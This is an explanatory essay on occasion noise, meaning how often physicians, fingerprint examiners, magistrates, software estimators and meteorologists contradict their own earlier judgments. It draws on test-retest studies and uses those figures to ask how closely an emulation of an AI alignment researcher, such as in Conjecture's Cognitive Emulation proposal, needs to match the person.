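# Occasion noise in expert judgment as a tolerance band for emulating individuals

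## What occasion noise is and why it matters for emulating a researcher

Occasion noise is unwanted variation in one person's judgments of the same case, with the same information, from one occasion to another. A fingerprint analyst who knows nothing else about the crime might declare a match one day and call the same comparison inconclusive on a later day. The Conversation gives this example in an account of an interview with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) collected cases of such reversals from medicine, law, forensic science and economic forecasting, and argued that people and organisations mostly overlook them.

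Occasion noise is a problem for anyone who relies on experts. It also complicates checking a machine built to answer as a particular expert would. The obvious way to check the machine is to compare its answers with the expert's, but the expert may answer the same question differently on another occasion.

### Bias and the three kinds of noise

The errors in a set of judgments have two components. Bias is their average, and noise is how much they vary. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony gives the example of people estimating how long a kitchen renovation will take. They all tend to guess too short, which is bias, and their guesses for the same kitchen differ, which is noise. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak that the mean squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. By that measure,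 ten units of noise reduce accuracy as much as ten units of bias.

Measuring noise does not require knowing the right answer, only how far apart judgments of the same case are. But noise is a property of a set of judgments, so it cannot be seen in a single one. An observer can sometimes recognise bias in a single hiring decision, but it makes no sense to say that noise produced a particular error.

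Sibony stresses the word "unwanted" in the definition. If two doctors give the same patient different diagnoses, at least one is wrong. But Kahneman told Nesterak that nobody should want film reviewers, or any creative process, to be uniform. Some of a researcher's work is creative, though much of it consists of judgments that can be right or wrong, such as whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

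Noise comes in three kinds. Level noise is a lasting difference between people's averages: *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book's scheme to cancer treatment, offers the example of an oncologist who consistently outlines larger areas for radiation than a colleague does. Stable pattern noise is a person's own lasting way of responding to particular cases, as when an oncologist draws wide around some types of tumour and narrow around others, compared with colleagues. The last kind is occasion noise, and the example in strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* is a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. (Usage varies a little. *Precision in the Face of Noise* treats occasion noise as a part of pattern noise, and the adjective "stable" marks off the rest.)

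An invented example shows how the three differ. Judges A and B each sentence the same burglar and the same fraudster twice, months apart, without noticing that the cases are repeats. The figures are months in prison.

| | Burglary, first time | Burglary, second time | Fraud, first time | Fraud, second time | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 25 | 29 | 43 | 39 | 34 |
| Judge B | 15 | 11 | 37 | 41 | 26 |

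If we assume, for simplicity, that these two occasions are typical, the average of a judge's two sentences in a case is that judge's central answer, the average answer the judge would give to the case over many occasions. A's central answers are 27 months for the burglary and 41 for the fraud, and B's are 13 and 39.

A averages 34 months and B averages 26, so each is 4 months from their joint average of 30, a difference called level noise. A's central answer exceeds B's by 14 months on the burglary and 2 on the fraud, whereas a difference in severity alone would make the gap 8 months on both. A is harder on burglars than A's general severity would predict, and this mismatch of 3 months per judge per case is stable pattern noise. Occasion noise is the remaining variation, which puts each sentence 2 months above or below the judge's own central answer for that case.

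The squares of level noise (16), stable pattern noise (9) and occasion noise (4) sum to 29, which is also the average squared distance of the eight sentences from the average for their case. The 20-month gap between the average burglary sentence and the average fraud sentence does not count as noise, because the crimes differ and the sentences should too. If the right sentences were 18 and 38 months, the judges would also have a shared bias of 2 months, and their mean squared error would be 4 + 29 = 33.

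In real data, the average of two noisy answers is itself noisy, so it gives only a rough estimate of a person's central answer.

### Why the same person has to judge twice

Each sentence in the table is a sum of four terms:

answer = average for the case + judge's level + judge's stable pattern on the case + occasion

If we subtract A's first burglary sentence from A's second, the first three terms cancel because they are the same on both days. The remaining 4 months are purely a difference between occasions. A test-retest study relies on this subtraction. The same person judges the same case at least twice, ideally without recognising it.

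Comparing two judges' sentences for the same case cancels only the case's average. On the first occasion, A gave the fraudster 6 months more than B did, but on the second, B gave him 2 months more than A. An investigator who had only the first pair of sentences would report that A judges fraud more harshly, and could not tell how much of the gap would remain if both judges sentenced him again.

The best-known figures on noise come from comparisons between people. In a noise audit, as Kahneman and his co-authors call it, an organisation gives the same case to many employees who do the same job and measures the spread of their answers. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly of an investment firm that asked its analysts to value the same company from the same accounts, and any two valuations differed by 44 percent on average. In a case Nesterak raised with Kahneman, executives at an insurer expected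 their underwriters to vary by about 10 percent, but the actual figure was about 55 percent. These figures don't measure how much one person's answer to the same case would change from one month to the next. Sibony's statement that about three quarters of a performance rating is noise has the same limitation, because it combines all three kinds of noise.

This emphasis suits the book's purpose. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise within one person was "very confusing" and that he and his coauthors cared mainly about noise across a system. Judges in a court system are supposed to be interchangeable, so for the court, A's general severity and special hardness on burglars are both defects. But someone emulating judge A needs to reproduce both traits, because they are most of what distinguishes A from B. Of the three kinds of noise, occasion noise is the only one that the emulation might not need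 to reproduce.

A repeat judgment measures occasion noise properly only if the expert does not recognise the case and has learned nothing relevant since the first answer. An expert who recognises the case can repeat the remembered answer and look steadier than they are. A longer gap makes recognition less likely but gives the expert more time to learn something, and a change that comes from new information is not noise. If a fingerprint analyst changes a verdict after hearing that the ballistics evidence points elsewhere, The Conversation classes that as bias. A physician who revises a diagnosis when a new test result arrives may be making no error. In practice, noise and real change are often mixed.

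Passing circumstances, by contrast, count as sources of occasion noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise* names fatigue and time pressure, and Kahneman cites the finding that judges' sentences vary with the temperature outside. Noise can therefore have a cause, and someone with a record of the weather might even predict part of the variation in sentences. That variation is still noise because the temperature gives the judge no information about the defendant.

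### Emulating a researcher

An output-level emulation is a system built to give the answers a particular person would give. Its builders judge it by those answers, not by how it reaches them. Here the person is a researcher, such as one who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The emulation might be asked whether a proof has a gap, or how likely a training method is to fail.

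Emulating a researcher is attractive because good alignment researchers are few, and a machine that shared their judgment could do more of their work. If it also stayed close to human judgment, people would have some idea of what to expect from it. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from the London startup Conjecture, is the fullest statement of this hope.

Conjecture started from the premise that developers do not understand the systems they train and cannot predict what abilities will appear. It proposed building "predictably boundable" systems, whose abilities stay within a human range and whose failures are human-like. People have long experience of the conditions in which human thinking works tolerably well, and they have built laws and institutions around its limits, so the argument does not assume that humans are especially good or safe. Conjecture's test of success was whether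 emulations could replace the humans in any scheme without drastically changing how the scheme behaves. Systems that passed could then speed up the search for alignment methods that would hold for much more capable AI.

Conjecture's proposal differed from output-level emulation in two ways. It concerned human reasoning in general rather than named individuals, and it required more than matching answers. Conjecture wanted systems "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." They could use neural networks or ordinary code, as long as nothing unaccounted for happened in the background. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, which followed in July 2023, described systems that show their reasoning in language a user can read and correct, with a human in charge throughout.

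The second difference affects why anyone would trust an emulation. Conjecture contrasted its plan with uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's brain into a computer. An upload would be a black box, and people who would trust it would do so because they trust the copying process to preserve the person. Conjecture's own systems were meant to earn trust by having reasoning that people could follow. An output-level emulation isn't copied from a brain, and people can't necessarily follow its reasoning, so the only reason to trust it is that its answers agree with the person's. That trust therefore depends on how well the answers agree and how well anyone can measure the agreement.

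Several readers who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Cognitive Emulation* complained that it contained no concrete research path, and one wrote that it sounded "like a wish" rather than a research agenda. Others thought that building such a system would be harder than building a dangerous one by ordinary means, and that Conjecture had started years too late to compete. One commenter doubted that humans were a good standard, because they are hard to interpret, hard to persuade and often unethical. Another answered that this matters little as long as some humans are good at these things, since those are the ones to emulate. That reply is fair, and it means the system must resemble the right human closely enough, rather than humans in general. In a further comment about simplified brain emulations, a reader asked how much detail a builder could drop before the result was too unlike the original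 person to trust.

In December 2024 the company published a roadmap for the plan, which it now called "Cognitive Software". In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Anyone who tries to emulate a researcher, whether by Conjecture's method or another, will still need to tell whether the emulation is close enough to the original.

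Conjecture's swap test allows some change in behaviour but not drastic change, and it sets no threshold between the two. The same researcher would also answer some questions differently on Thursday than on Monday. This inconsistency, called occasion noise, therefore looks like a natural unit for measuring how far an emulation departs from the person.

An emulation can match a person more closely than the person matches themselves. In the table, judge A's two sentences for the burglary are 25 and 29 months, which are 4 months apart. A machine that answered 27 months every time would be only 2 months from each, so by that measure it agrees with A better than A does. But an investigator who had only the first sentence would see a 2-month error and could not tell whether the machine was wrong about A or A had been lenient that day. A record of a person's answers may therefore not show how well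 an emulation matches them.

It seems unreasonable to reject an emulation for differing from A by 3 months when A's own judgments of the same case differ by 4 months from one occasion to another. It seems just as unreasonable to excuse an emulation that is always 3 months too harsh, since A's own deviations go in both directions and average out. A's variation may also be a defect that an emulation would do better to leave out. The size of a person's occasion noise is relevant to what people should accept from an emulation, but it cannot settle the question, which depends on what they want the emulation for.

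## How often physicians, fingerprint examiners and magistrates contradict themselves

Research on how consistently a professional judges the same case was scattered and uneven when Ashton (2000) reviewed it in *A Review and Analysis of Research on the Test-Retest Reliability of Professional Judgment*. He included only studies in which professionals judged identical cases twice, in a task that reasonably resembled their daily work. The studies clustered in four areas: medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources management, and business.

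Ashton distinguished two kinds of study. Some repeated cases within a single session, which tests what he called internal consistency. Others had professionals repeat the whole task a few days to several months later, which tests temporal stability. A person who sees a case twice in one afternoon has had the same night's sleep and the same recent caseload both times, so a single session misses any noise that comes from changes in those conditions. The person is also more likely to remember the first answer. Average reliability differed between the two kinds of study and between fields. Ashton concluded that knowledge of so basic a property of human judgment was "quite meager".

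Later studies have filled some of the gap, including in fingerprint examination and law, which were not among his four areas. Most of them report retest agreement, the share of repeated cases on which a person gives the same answer both times. This measure suits choices among a few categories, such as diagnoses or bail decisions, but numerical estimates need other measures.

### Pathologists rereading the same slides

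A pathologist diagnoses a biopsy by examining a thin slice of tissue under a microscope. The same pathologist can examine the same slide again months later, which makes it unusually easy to test whether they repeat their diagnosis. Joann Elmore became interested in inconsistent diagnoses as a patient, when three pathologists read her skin biopsy and gave three different answers, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma.

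Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, recruited 187 pathologists from 10 US states, each of whom read 48 slides of moles and melanomas. At least eight months later, 118 of them read the same glass slides again, though some read only 36 of the 48. The researchers changed the order of the slides and did not mention that the cases were repeats.

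Participants could choose from 56 diagnostic terms, and the 36 pathologists who read one slide used 18 of them. To avoid counting mere changes of wording, the researchers grouped the terms into five classes by the treatment each would call for, and counted two readings as consistent if they fell in the same class. Even so, pathologists agreed with their own earlier reading only 67 percent of the time.

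Readings of breast biopsies were more consistent. In a similar study, 49 pathologists from eight states read the same 60 specimens twice, at least nine months apart. The table shows the percentage of second readings that matched the first, for the same pathologist and for a different one. "Atypia" means that cells look abnormal but are not cancer, and a cancer "in situ" has not grown into the surrounding tissue.

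| Diagnosis | Same pathologist | Different pathologist |
|---|---|---|
| Skin I: ordinary mole or mild atypia | 77 | 71 |
| Skin II: moderate atypia | 35 | 25 |
| Skin III: severe atypia or melanoma in situ | 60 | 45 |
| Skin IV: thin invasive melanoma | 63 | 46 |
| Skin V: thicker invasive melanoma | 83 | 77 |
| Breast: benign without atypia | 84 | 77 |
| Breast: atypia | 53 | 43 |
| Breast: ductal carcinoma in situ | 84 | 79 |
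| Breast: invasive cancer | 92 | 89 |

Agreement is highest at the ends of each scale, partly because a stray reading can enter a middle class from above or below but an end class from only one side. Slides once called moderate atypia therefore include stray readings from both directions. This can't be the whole explanation, because ductal carcinoma in situ also sits between two other diagnoses, and pathologists repeated it as often as they repeated a benign one. Atypia itself seems hard to classify consistently.

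Some of the reversals were large. Pathologists initially placed a skin lesion in class II 644 times. On the second reading, they moved 170 of these down to class I and 182 up to class III, and they called 65 of the 644, or one in ten, invasive melanoma. The suggested treatment for class II is at most a further excision with a margin under 5 millimetres. For invasive melanoma, the margin is at least a centimetre, and the patient may need further treatment.

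The 67 percent figure would understate self-agreement for a pathologist who mostly sees ordinary moles, because Elmore and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases. Their expert panel placed only 10 percent of the study's cases in class I, whereas about 83 percent of such biopsies belong there in practice. An overall rate of self-agreement therefore depends on the cases as well as the person.

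Across all the skin slides in the table, two different pathologists disagreed 45 percent of the time, and one pathologist disagreed with their own earlier reading 33 percent of the time. Self-contradiction was almost three quarters as common as disagreement between colleagues. Someone trying to tell from the diagnoses alone whether a second set of readings came from the same pathologist or a random colleague would have to rely on a difference of only 12 percentage points. Evidence that an emulation matches a particular pathologist, rather than a generic member of the profession, has to come from a similarly narrow gap.

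### What training and clearer categories can do

Much higher figures are possible. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues, 2026) describes courses that taught 751 pathologists to score the percentage of lung tumour cells that carry the protein PD-L1 on their surface. This percentage helps doctors decide whether a patient should receive the drug pembrolizumab, with cut-offs at 1 percent and 50 percent.

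About 300 of the pathologists took a two-day version of the course. After a lecture, demonstrations and a practice test, they scored 20 cases on the first day and 25 on the second. Fifteen of the second day's cases were repeats from the first day with new labels. A pathologist's two scores for a repeated case fell on the same side of the 1 percent cut-off 95.9 percent of the time, and on the same side of the 50 percent cut-off 91.4 percent of the time.

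It is tempting to credit the training for the difference between these figures and the 67 percent for skin biopsies. But the two tasks differ in several other ways:

- The repeats came one day apart, not eight months, so some pathologists may have remembered cases.
- Participants needed at least 85 percent on self-agreement, as well as on agreement with the experts, to earn the full certificate, which gave them a reason to take care.
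- Each cut-off allows only two answers, and two people who guess at random between two answers will agree half the time.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for the last of these. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa for self-agreement was 0.87 and 0.83 at the two PD-L1 cut-offs and averaged 0.57 for the skin biopsies, so self-agreement was still higher on the narrow task after the correction. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from training, because no untrained group took the same test.

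Training did not eliminate disagreement about borderline cases. An expert panel scored one of the tumours at 60 percent, but the participants' average was 44.6 percent, and nearly half scored it below the 50 percent cut-off. A patient with that tumour could receive different treatment depending on who read the slide.

The choice of categories also affects self-agreement. *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging* (Elmore, Elder and colleagues, 2018) re-sorted the existing readings of the skin study's invasive melanomas under a newer edition of the staging rules. The old rules separated early melanomas from later ones partly by whether the pathologist saw dividing cells, which are easy to miss in thin tumours. The new rules dropped that criterion and relied on thickness and ulceration. Self-agreement on the earliest invasive melanomas rose from 59 to 64 percent, though the new rules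 also changed which tumours belonged in that group. For the thicker ones it rose from 74 to 77 percent, which could be chance. So when someone compares an emulation's answers with a person's, part of the measured inconsistency will come from the answer format, and a better-designed question can reduce it.

### Fingerprint examiners after seven months

Fingerprint examiners also compare fixed images, and researchers who collect the prints themselves know the right answer. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues from the FBI Laboratory and the research company Noblis used such prints to study both consistency and error.

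The examiners worked on pairs of images, each with a "latent", the sort of partial print left at a crime scene, and a clean print from a known person. An examiner first decided whether the latent was good enough to use. If it was, the examiner chose identification (the same finger made both prints), exclusion (it did not) or inconclusive. The researchers searched an FBI database of some 580 million fingers for close lookalikes to make the non-matching pairs hard.

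Of the 169 examiners who took the first test, 72 took a second about seven months later. Each received 25 pairs from their own first test, without learning that they had seen them before. The researchers had reported no results in the meantime, so the examiners had no feedback to learn from, and changed answers probably reflect noise rather than new knowledge.

Fingerprint examiners repeated 89.1 percent of their correct identifications and about 90 percent of their exclusions. Most changes were to or from a non-decision. Among the randomly chosen non-matching pairs, for example, examiners changed 44 of 470 exclusions, all to non-decisions. Examiners were inconsistent mostly about whether the evidence was sufficient to decide, and much less about whether it showed a match.

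The study also contains a rare comparison between short and long gaps between repeated decisions, the distinction Ashton had drawn. When examiners saw the same latent print twice within hours or days during the first test, they repeated 92.2 percent of their decisions about whether it could support an identification. After seven months, they repeated 89.7 percent. About three quarters of the inconsistency seen after seven months was therefore already present after a week or so.

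This suggests that a short wait may be enough to measure a person's occasion noise when the material is as hard to remember as partial fingerprints. A researcher who has spent an hour looking for a gap in a proof will probably recognise the proof a week later, so a short wait may not be enough for proofs.

### Which of the fingerprint errors were noise

An expert may get a case wrong because their usual answer to it is wrong, or because their usual answer is right but they departed from it on one occasion. Only the second kind of mistake is occasion noise. A single test cannot distinguish the two, but a retest gives some indication, because mistakes of the first kind tend to recur.

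The most serious error in this field is a false positive, which ties a person to a print that someone else left. Five examiners made six such errors on the first test. The researchers retested four of the six, and none recurred. Two of the decisions changed to exclusions, and in the other two the examiner declined to conclude. Four retests are weak evidence, because even if false positives had a 30 percent chance of recurring, four retests would show no repeats about a quarter of the time. But other evidence also suggests that the errors were isolated slips. They occurred on six different pairs of prints, so no two examiners made the same one, and 645 retests on randomly chosen non-matching pairs produced no new false positives.

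False negatives, in which an examiner wrongly excludes a true match, were far more common, and 85 percent of the examiners in the first test made at least one. When Ulery and colleagues retested 226 of these errors, examiners repeated 68 of them (30 percent), reached no conclusion in 111, and made the correct identification in 47.

The 30 percent falls between the rates we would expect from random lapses and from settled views. The retested examiners wrongly excluded fewer than 9 percent of true matches overall, so they would repeat an earlier error at about that rate if each wrong exclusion were a random lapse, unrelated to the examiner or the prints. They would repeat nearly all their errors if every one reflected a settled view.

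The result fell in between partly because some pairs are more likely than others to be wrongly excluded, whoever examines them. When one examiner had wrongly excluded a pair, the estimated chance that a different examiner would do the same was 19 percent, about double the ordinary rate. The rise from 19 to 30 percent comes from having the same examiner look again. Ulery and colleagues attribute much of that rise to differences in how prone examiners are to wrong exclusions, which is level noise in Kahneman's scheme.

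So examiners repeated only a minority of their wrong exclusions when retested. The retest can't show whether they would make the same mistake every time on 30 percent of these pairs and never again on the rest, or whether they have a 30 percent chance of a mistake on each pair. Distinguishing these possibilities would require examiners to judge each pair several more times.

An emulation that always gives the examiner's central answer would reproduce the 68 repeated errors in the first case, because they are part of how the examiner sees those prints. In the second case it would make none of them, because a wrong exclusion would never be the examiner's most frequent answer. Someone who checked either emulation against the first test alone would find many disagreements, and in most of them the emulation would have given an answer that the examiner would later prefer.

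As a group, the examiners' error rate did not change significantly once the researchers adjusted for the different mix of cases. Their mistakes were largely on different prints than before, and included wrong exclusions on pairs they had previously handled without error.

### Magistrates deciding the same bail case twice

When an English court adjourns a criminal case, magistrates decide whether to grant the defendant bail without conditions, grant it with conditions such as living at a given address, or send the defendant to custody in the meantime. Most magistrates are volunteers without legal qualifications. In *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, a doctoral thesis at City University, London, Dhami (2001) studied how they make this decision.

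In the part of her research that tested individuals, Dhami asked 81 magistrates from 44 randomly selected courts in England and Wales to make bail decisions on hypothetical cases (later described in Dhami, 2004). The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic*, a report of her conference talk on the research, says there were 27 cases, with offences from shoplifting to grievous bodily harm. Seven of the cases appeared a second time with only the defendant's name changed. A name can hint at a person's background, so the pairs were not perfectly identical, but the facts a magistrate ought to weigh were the same.

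More than two thirds of the magistrates contradicted themselves on at least one of the duplicates, and experience made no difference. The thesis likewise concludes that most magistrates were inconsistent to some degree, and that all of them departed from the most common decision on some cases.

The two-thirds figure is a share of magistrates, while the fingerprint examiners' 90 percent agreement is a share of decisions, so the two can't be compared directly. If every magistrate had the same chance of repeating any given decision, that chance would have to be about 85 percent for a third of them to repeat all seven, because 0.85⁷ is roughly a third. If each inconsistent magistrate changed only one decision, the overall rate of agreement would be about 90 percent, the highest rate these results allow. The true rate could be well below 85 percent if some magistrates reversed themselves often.

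The same arithmetic shows that counting inconsistent people can make experts look less reliable than counting inconsistent decisions does. A fingerprint examiner who repeats 90 percent of decisions has only a 7 percent chance of repeating all 25 on the retest, so almost every examiner would be inconsistent by the standard that the newspaper applied to magistrates.

Dhami also built something like a simple emulation of each magistrate by fitting three rules to the magistrate's decisions on one set of cases and testing them on decisions she had held back. Two of the rules combined many facts about the defendant and the offence. The third checked only a few facts and based the decision on one of them, and it described and predicted the magistrates' decisions better than the other two. Some magistrates seemed to rely on facts that the bail law does not mention but did not report these as influential,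 so their own accounts would have been a poor guide for reproducing their decisions.

A fixed rule, however sophisticated, always gives the same answer to the same facts. If a magistrate bails a defendant in one version of a case and jails him in another with the same facts, the rule must be wrong about one of the two decisions.

### Why court records cannot replace repeated cases

Similar cases in court records can't isolate occasion noise, though courts make so many decisions that searching for such cases might seem easier than asking magistrates to judge invented ones. Researchers have long used similar cases to study disagreement between courts, and Dhami reviews that work.

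The subtraction behind a test-retest study works only if the case is the same both times. If the two cases are merely similar, subtraction still removes the judge's general severity, but not the differences between the cases or in how the judge responds to them. Two burglars of the same age with the same record may differ in how they behaved in court, what their lawyers argued or how serious the damage was. A judge who treats them differently may be responding to something real that the clerk did not write down.

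Matching cases on more facts reduces this problem but cannot show that it is gone. Closer matching leaves fewer pairs to compare, and nobody can match on information missing from the file. Dhami observed real bail hearings in two courts and found that even the magistrates often lacked some information. The decisions she observed also came from benches, the small groups in which lay magistrates sit, so a difference between two decisions by a bench might reflect who was sitting that day.

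Records can also understate how inconsistent a judge is. A judge may remember the decision in an earlier burglary case and deliberately follow it, which would make the judge look more consistent than two independent judgments would.

Court records are still useful for related questions. If a court assigns cases at random, judges' caseloads will be similar on average, so a lasting gap between two judges' average sentences will indicate level noise. Records can also show that an irrelevant circumstance, such as the outdoor temperature Kahneman mentions, affects judgments on average. That finding establishes that some occasion noise exists, but it captures only the part associated with the weather and leaves out the effects of anything unrecorded.

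Invented cases have their own weakness, since a magistrate reading a description faces no defendant and no real consequences. Elmore and colleagues raise a similar concern about their slides. They write that they would ideally have slipped the biopsies unnoticed into pathologists' normal work, but that this was impractical with so many pathologists and cases. Such a test is at least conceivable for slides and fingerprints, but not for bail, because no court can bring the same defendant back for the same first hearing.

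### Borderline cases

Pathologists repeat their diagnoses of obvious cancers but waver on atypia, and fingerprint examiners waver over whether a print contains enough detail. Ulery and colleagues suggest that examiners waver because the quality of the evidence varies continuously, but they have to choose one of a few categories. Near the line between two categories, a small change in what the examiner notices, or in how much evidence the examiner demands, is enough to change the answer. Ulery and colleagues cite earlier work by Dror and colleagues in which examiners counted a different number of features when they looked at the same print again.

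In an invented example, a pathologist estimates the percentage of tumour cells that carry PD-L1, but reports only whether it is at least 50. Repeated estimates for the same tumour are normally distributed around the pathologist's own average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for every tumour. If *p* is the chance that one estimate reaches 50, the chance that two readings agree is *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

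| Pathologist's central answer | Chance that one estimate reaches 50 | Chance that two readings agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 60 percent | 84 percent | 73 percent |
| 70 percent | 98 percent | 96 percent |
| 80 percent | over 99 percent | over 99 percent |

This pathologist is equally noisy on all four tumours, but would look almost perfectly reliable on the last and no better than chance on the first. An investigator who saw only the categories could not tell whether the pathologist's perception was less steady on the first tumour or whether that tumour was closer to the boundary between categories.

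Saying that people change their minds on borderline cases is circular if "borderline" just means "a case on which people change their minds". The fingerprint study avoids this by using two separate signs of difficulty, one of which is disagreement among colleagues. In the first test, the examiners agreed unanimously about whether to make an identification on 257 of the 389 matching pairs in this comparison. At least one examiner later changed their decision on only 2 of those 257 pairs, compared with 44 of the other 132.

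The other sign is how difficult the examiner rated the comparison at the time. Examiners later repeated 92 percent of the identifications they had rated medium or easier, but only 69 percent of those they had rated difficult. For exclusions, the figures were 88 and 70 percent. However, the ratings did not predict which wrong exclusions an examiner would repeat.

General confidence is much less informative than these case-by-case ratings. In the skin study, 86 percent of the pathologists said they were at least moderately confident in assessing such lesions. All of Dhami's magistrates were highly confident in their decisions. When she gave some magistrates the extra background that official bail information schemes provide, their confidence rose but their decisions did not change.

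Nobody has shown that AI researchers follow the same pattern, but much of their work also requires turning a continuous impression of the evidence into a verdict. If they do follow it, a researcher's consistency on routine questions would be a poor guide to their consistency on hard ones. Their answers would be most likely to change on questions where competent colleagues disagree, and people would mostly consult an emulated researcher about those questions.

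## How much forecasters, estimators and reviewers vary on repeated cases

Many of a researcher's answers are numbers, such as estimates of how long an experiment will take, how likely a result is, or how good a paper is on a scale from 1 to 10. Numerical answers show occasion noise more directly than categorical ones because they also record changes within a category.

Repeated cases provide less evidence about software estimators and forecasters than about physicians, and almost none about reviewers of research.

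### Software professionals estimating the same task twice

When Grimstad and Jørgensen wrote *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort* (2007), they knew of no earlier test of whether software professionals repeat their own estimates. They paid seven experienced consultants to estimate how many hours they would need to program and test changes that real users had requested to a web-based database system. One change was to rewrite all the code that reads the database to use a particular programming library.

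The consultants worked in three half-day sessions about a month apart. In each, they estimated 20 tasks in a fixed order and could not go back to earlier answers. Six tasks appeared in two sessions, which gave 42 pairs of estimates. Grimstad and Jørgensen expressed the difference within a pair as a percentage of the smaller estimate, so 10 hours on one occasion and 15 on the other is a difference of 50 percent.

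The median difference between paired estimates was 50 percent, and the mean was 71 percent. Only 7 of the 42 pairs were identical, and every consultant at least doubled or halved an estimate once. The totals below are sums of each consultant's published estimates for the six tasks.

| Consultant | Median difference (percent) | Mean difference (percent) | Total hours, first time | Total hours, second time |
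|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 40 | 98 | 120 |
| 2 | 87 | 91 | 34 | 47 |
| 3 | 88 | 90 | 23 | 33 |
| 4 | 24 | 38 | 30 | 28 |
| 5 | 75 | 97 | 112 | 72 |
| 6 | 71 | 94 | 65 | 80 |
| 7 | 49 | 48 | 49 | 36 |

The consultants' estimates rose between sessions in 18 pairs and fell in 17, and the grand total went from 411 hours to 416. Learning might have moved the estimates in a common direction, so noise is a more plausible explanation, although an individual could still have learned something that the others did not.

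Small tasks can inflate percentage differences, since a change from one hour to two counts as 100 percent. But in the eight pairs where both estimates exceeded eight hours, the mean difference was still about 65 percent. (The paper gives 93 percent for these pairs, which does not match its list of estimates.) Adding tasks together reduced the variation only a little. The median difference between a consultant's two totals was 36 percent.

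The consultants also differed more from one another than from themselves. The median difference between two consultants' first estimates for the same task was 89 percent, against 50 percent for one consultant on two occasions. The three consultants with the highest totals the first time also had the three highest the second time. So each person's general level is visible despite the noise, and an emulation of consultant 1 that gave consultant 3's estimates would be easy to catch.

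It is less clear that some consultants are noisier than others. The medians range from 11 to 88 percent, but each is based on six pairs. Consultant 1 has the lowest median but still estimated one task at 16 hours the first time and 40 the second.

The correlation between first and second estimates was 0.7, even though the two typically differed by 50 percent. Under standard assumptions, this correlation equals the reliability of the estimates, meaning the share of their variation that is not occasion noise. The estimates ranged from 1 to 80 hours, so even large inconsistencies were modest compared with the differences between tasks and between people. The correlation therefore gives a manager some assurance about which of two jobs is bigger, but the differences between first and second estimates are a better guide to how far a particular estimate might move.

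If two estimates differ by 50 percent, each is 20 percent away from their midpoint. Grimstad and Jørgensen conclude that estimators this inconsistent can't be expected to get much closer than 20 percent to the true effort. An emulation that always gave the midpoint would likewise miss either recorded estimate by 20 percent.

Consistency alone doesn't make an estimator good, since someone who answers "10 hours" to everything is perfectly consistent. The experimenters had chosen three consultants with a record of accurate estimates, three with a record of inaccurate ones and one in between. The accurate ones were not clearly more consistent. The correlation between past error and inconsistency was −0.3, the opposite of what one would expect, but it became 0.4 when the experimenters left out consultant 1. Seven people are too few to settle whether accurate estimators are more consistent.

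The experimenters also assumed, without checking, that nobody recognised the repeated tasks. Recognising them would probably have made the consultants look more consistent than they are, and the written requests probably did too, because they were more precise than is usual in the industry. All but one of the consultants called the tasks typical of their work, so the result is unlikely to be just a product of the laboratory, but the experiment needs repeating with more people.

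### Weather forecasters

Grimstad and Jørgensen cite work by Shanteau and colleagues that found weather forecasters far more consistent, on average, than stockbrokers. The clearest repeated-case experiment is a study of hail by Stewart, Moninger and colleagues (1989), which Hammond and Lusk (1991) reprint in full in *Effects of Stress on Judgment and Decision Making In Dynamic Tasks*.

Seven research meteorologists saw radar data from 75 storm scans, each reduced to six readings such as echo strength and amount of rotation. For each scan they gave the probability of any significant hail within 30 minutes, and of severe hail. The last part of the session mixed in 25 earlier scans. The session took less than two hours, and no meteorologist reported noticing the repeats.

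The correlation between a meteorologist's first and second forecasts ranged from 0.89 to 0.95 for any hail and from 0.69 to 0.97 for severe hail. The 0.69 is low in large part because of a single scan, for which the forecaster said 10 percent the first time and 50 percent the second. Without that scan, his correlation rises to 0.82. Severe hail followed only about one scan in twenty, so there were probably few high forecasts, and a few such forecasts can strongly affect a correlation. Twenty-five repeats are also not many for measuring one person's reliability.

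Like the pathologists, the meteorologists agreed with themselves only a little more than with their colleagues. The median correlation was 0.93 between one meteorologist's repeated forecasts of any hail and 0.86 between the forecasts of two meteorologists.

The study also included two early attempts to emulate forecasters. One was HAIL, an expert system with 250 rules written to follow one meteorologist's thinking as closely as possible. The other was a simple formula for each participant, a weighted sum of the six radar readings with weights fitted to that person's forecasts. The formulas reproduced every participant's forecasts better than HAIL did, including those of the meteorologist HAIL was modeled on. They accounted for 80 to 92 percent of the variation in the forecasts, which was nearly all of the consistent variation.

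This was so even though the meteorologists invariably said that they combined the readings in more complicated ways. The result gives some support for judging an emulation by its answers. But matching answers can reveal little about reasoning, because the readings tended to rise and fall together, so quite different weightings could produce similar forecasts.

The forecasts were consistent but not especially accurate. Of the 14 sets (seven people, two kinds of hail), 10 had a larger squared error than a forecaster would get by giving hail's average frequency every time. The main fault was bias, which doesn't lower a retest correlation because it recurs when the forecaster judges the same case again.

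The experiment made consistency easier because the repeats came within a single sitting and the meteorologists received the radar readings ready-made instead of extracting them from a display. Stewart and colleagues expected forecasts in the field to be less consistent, because consistency generally falls as a task becomes more complex and involves more information.

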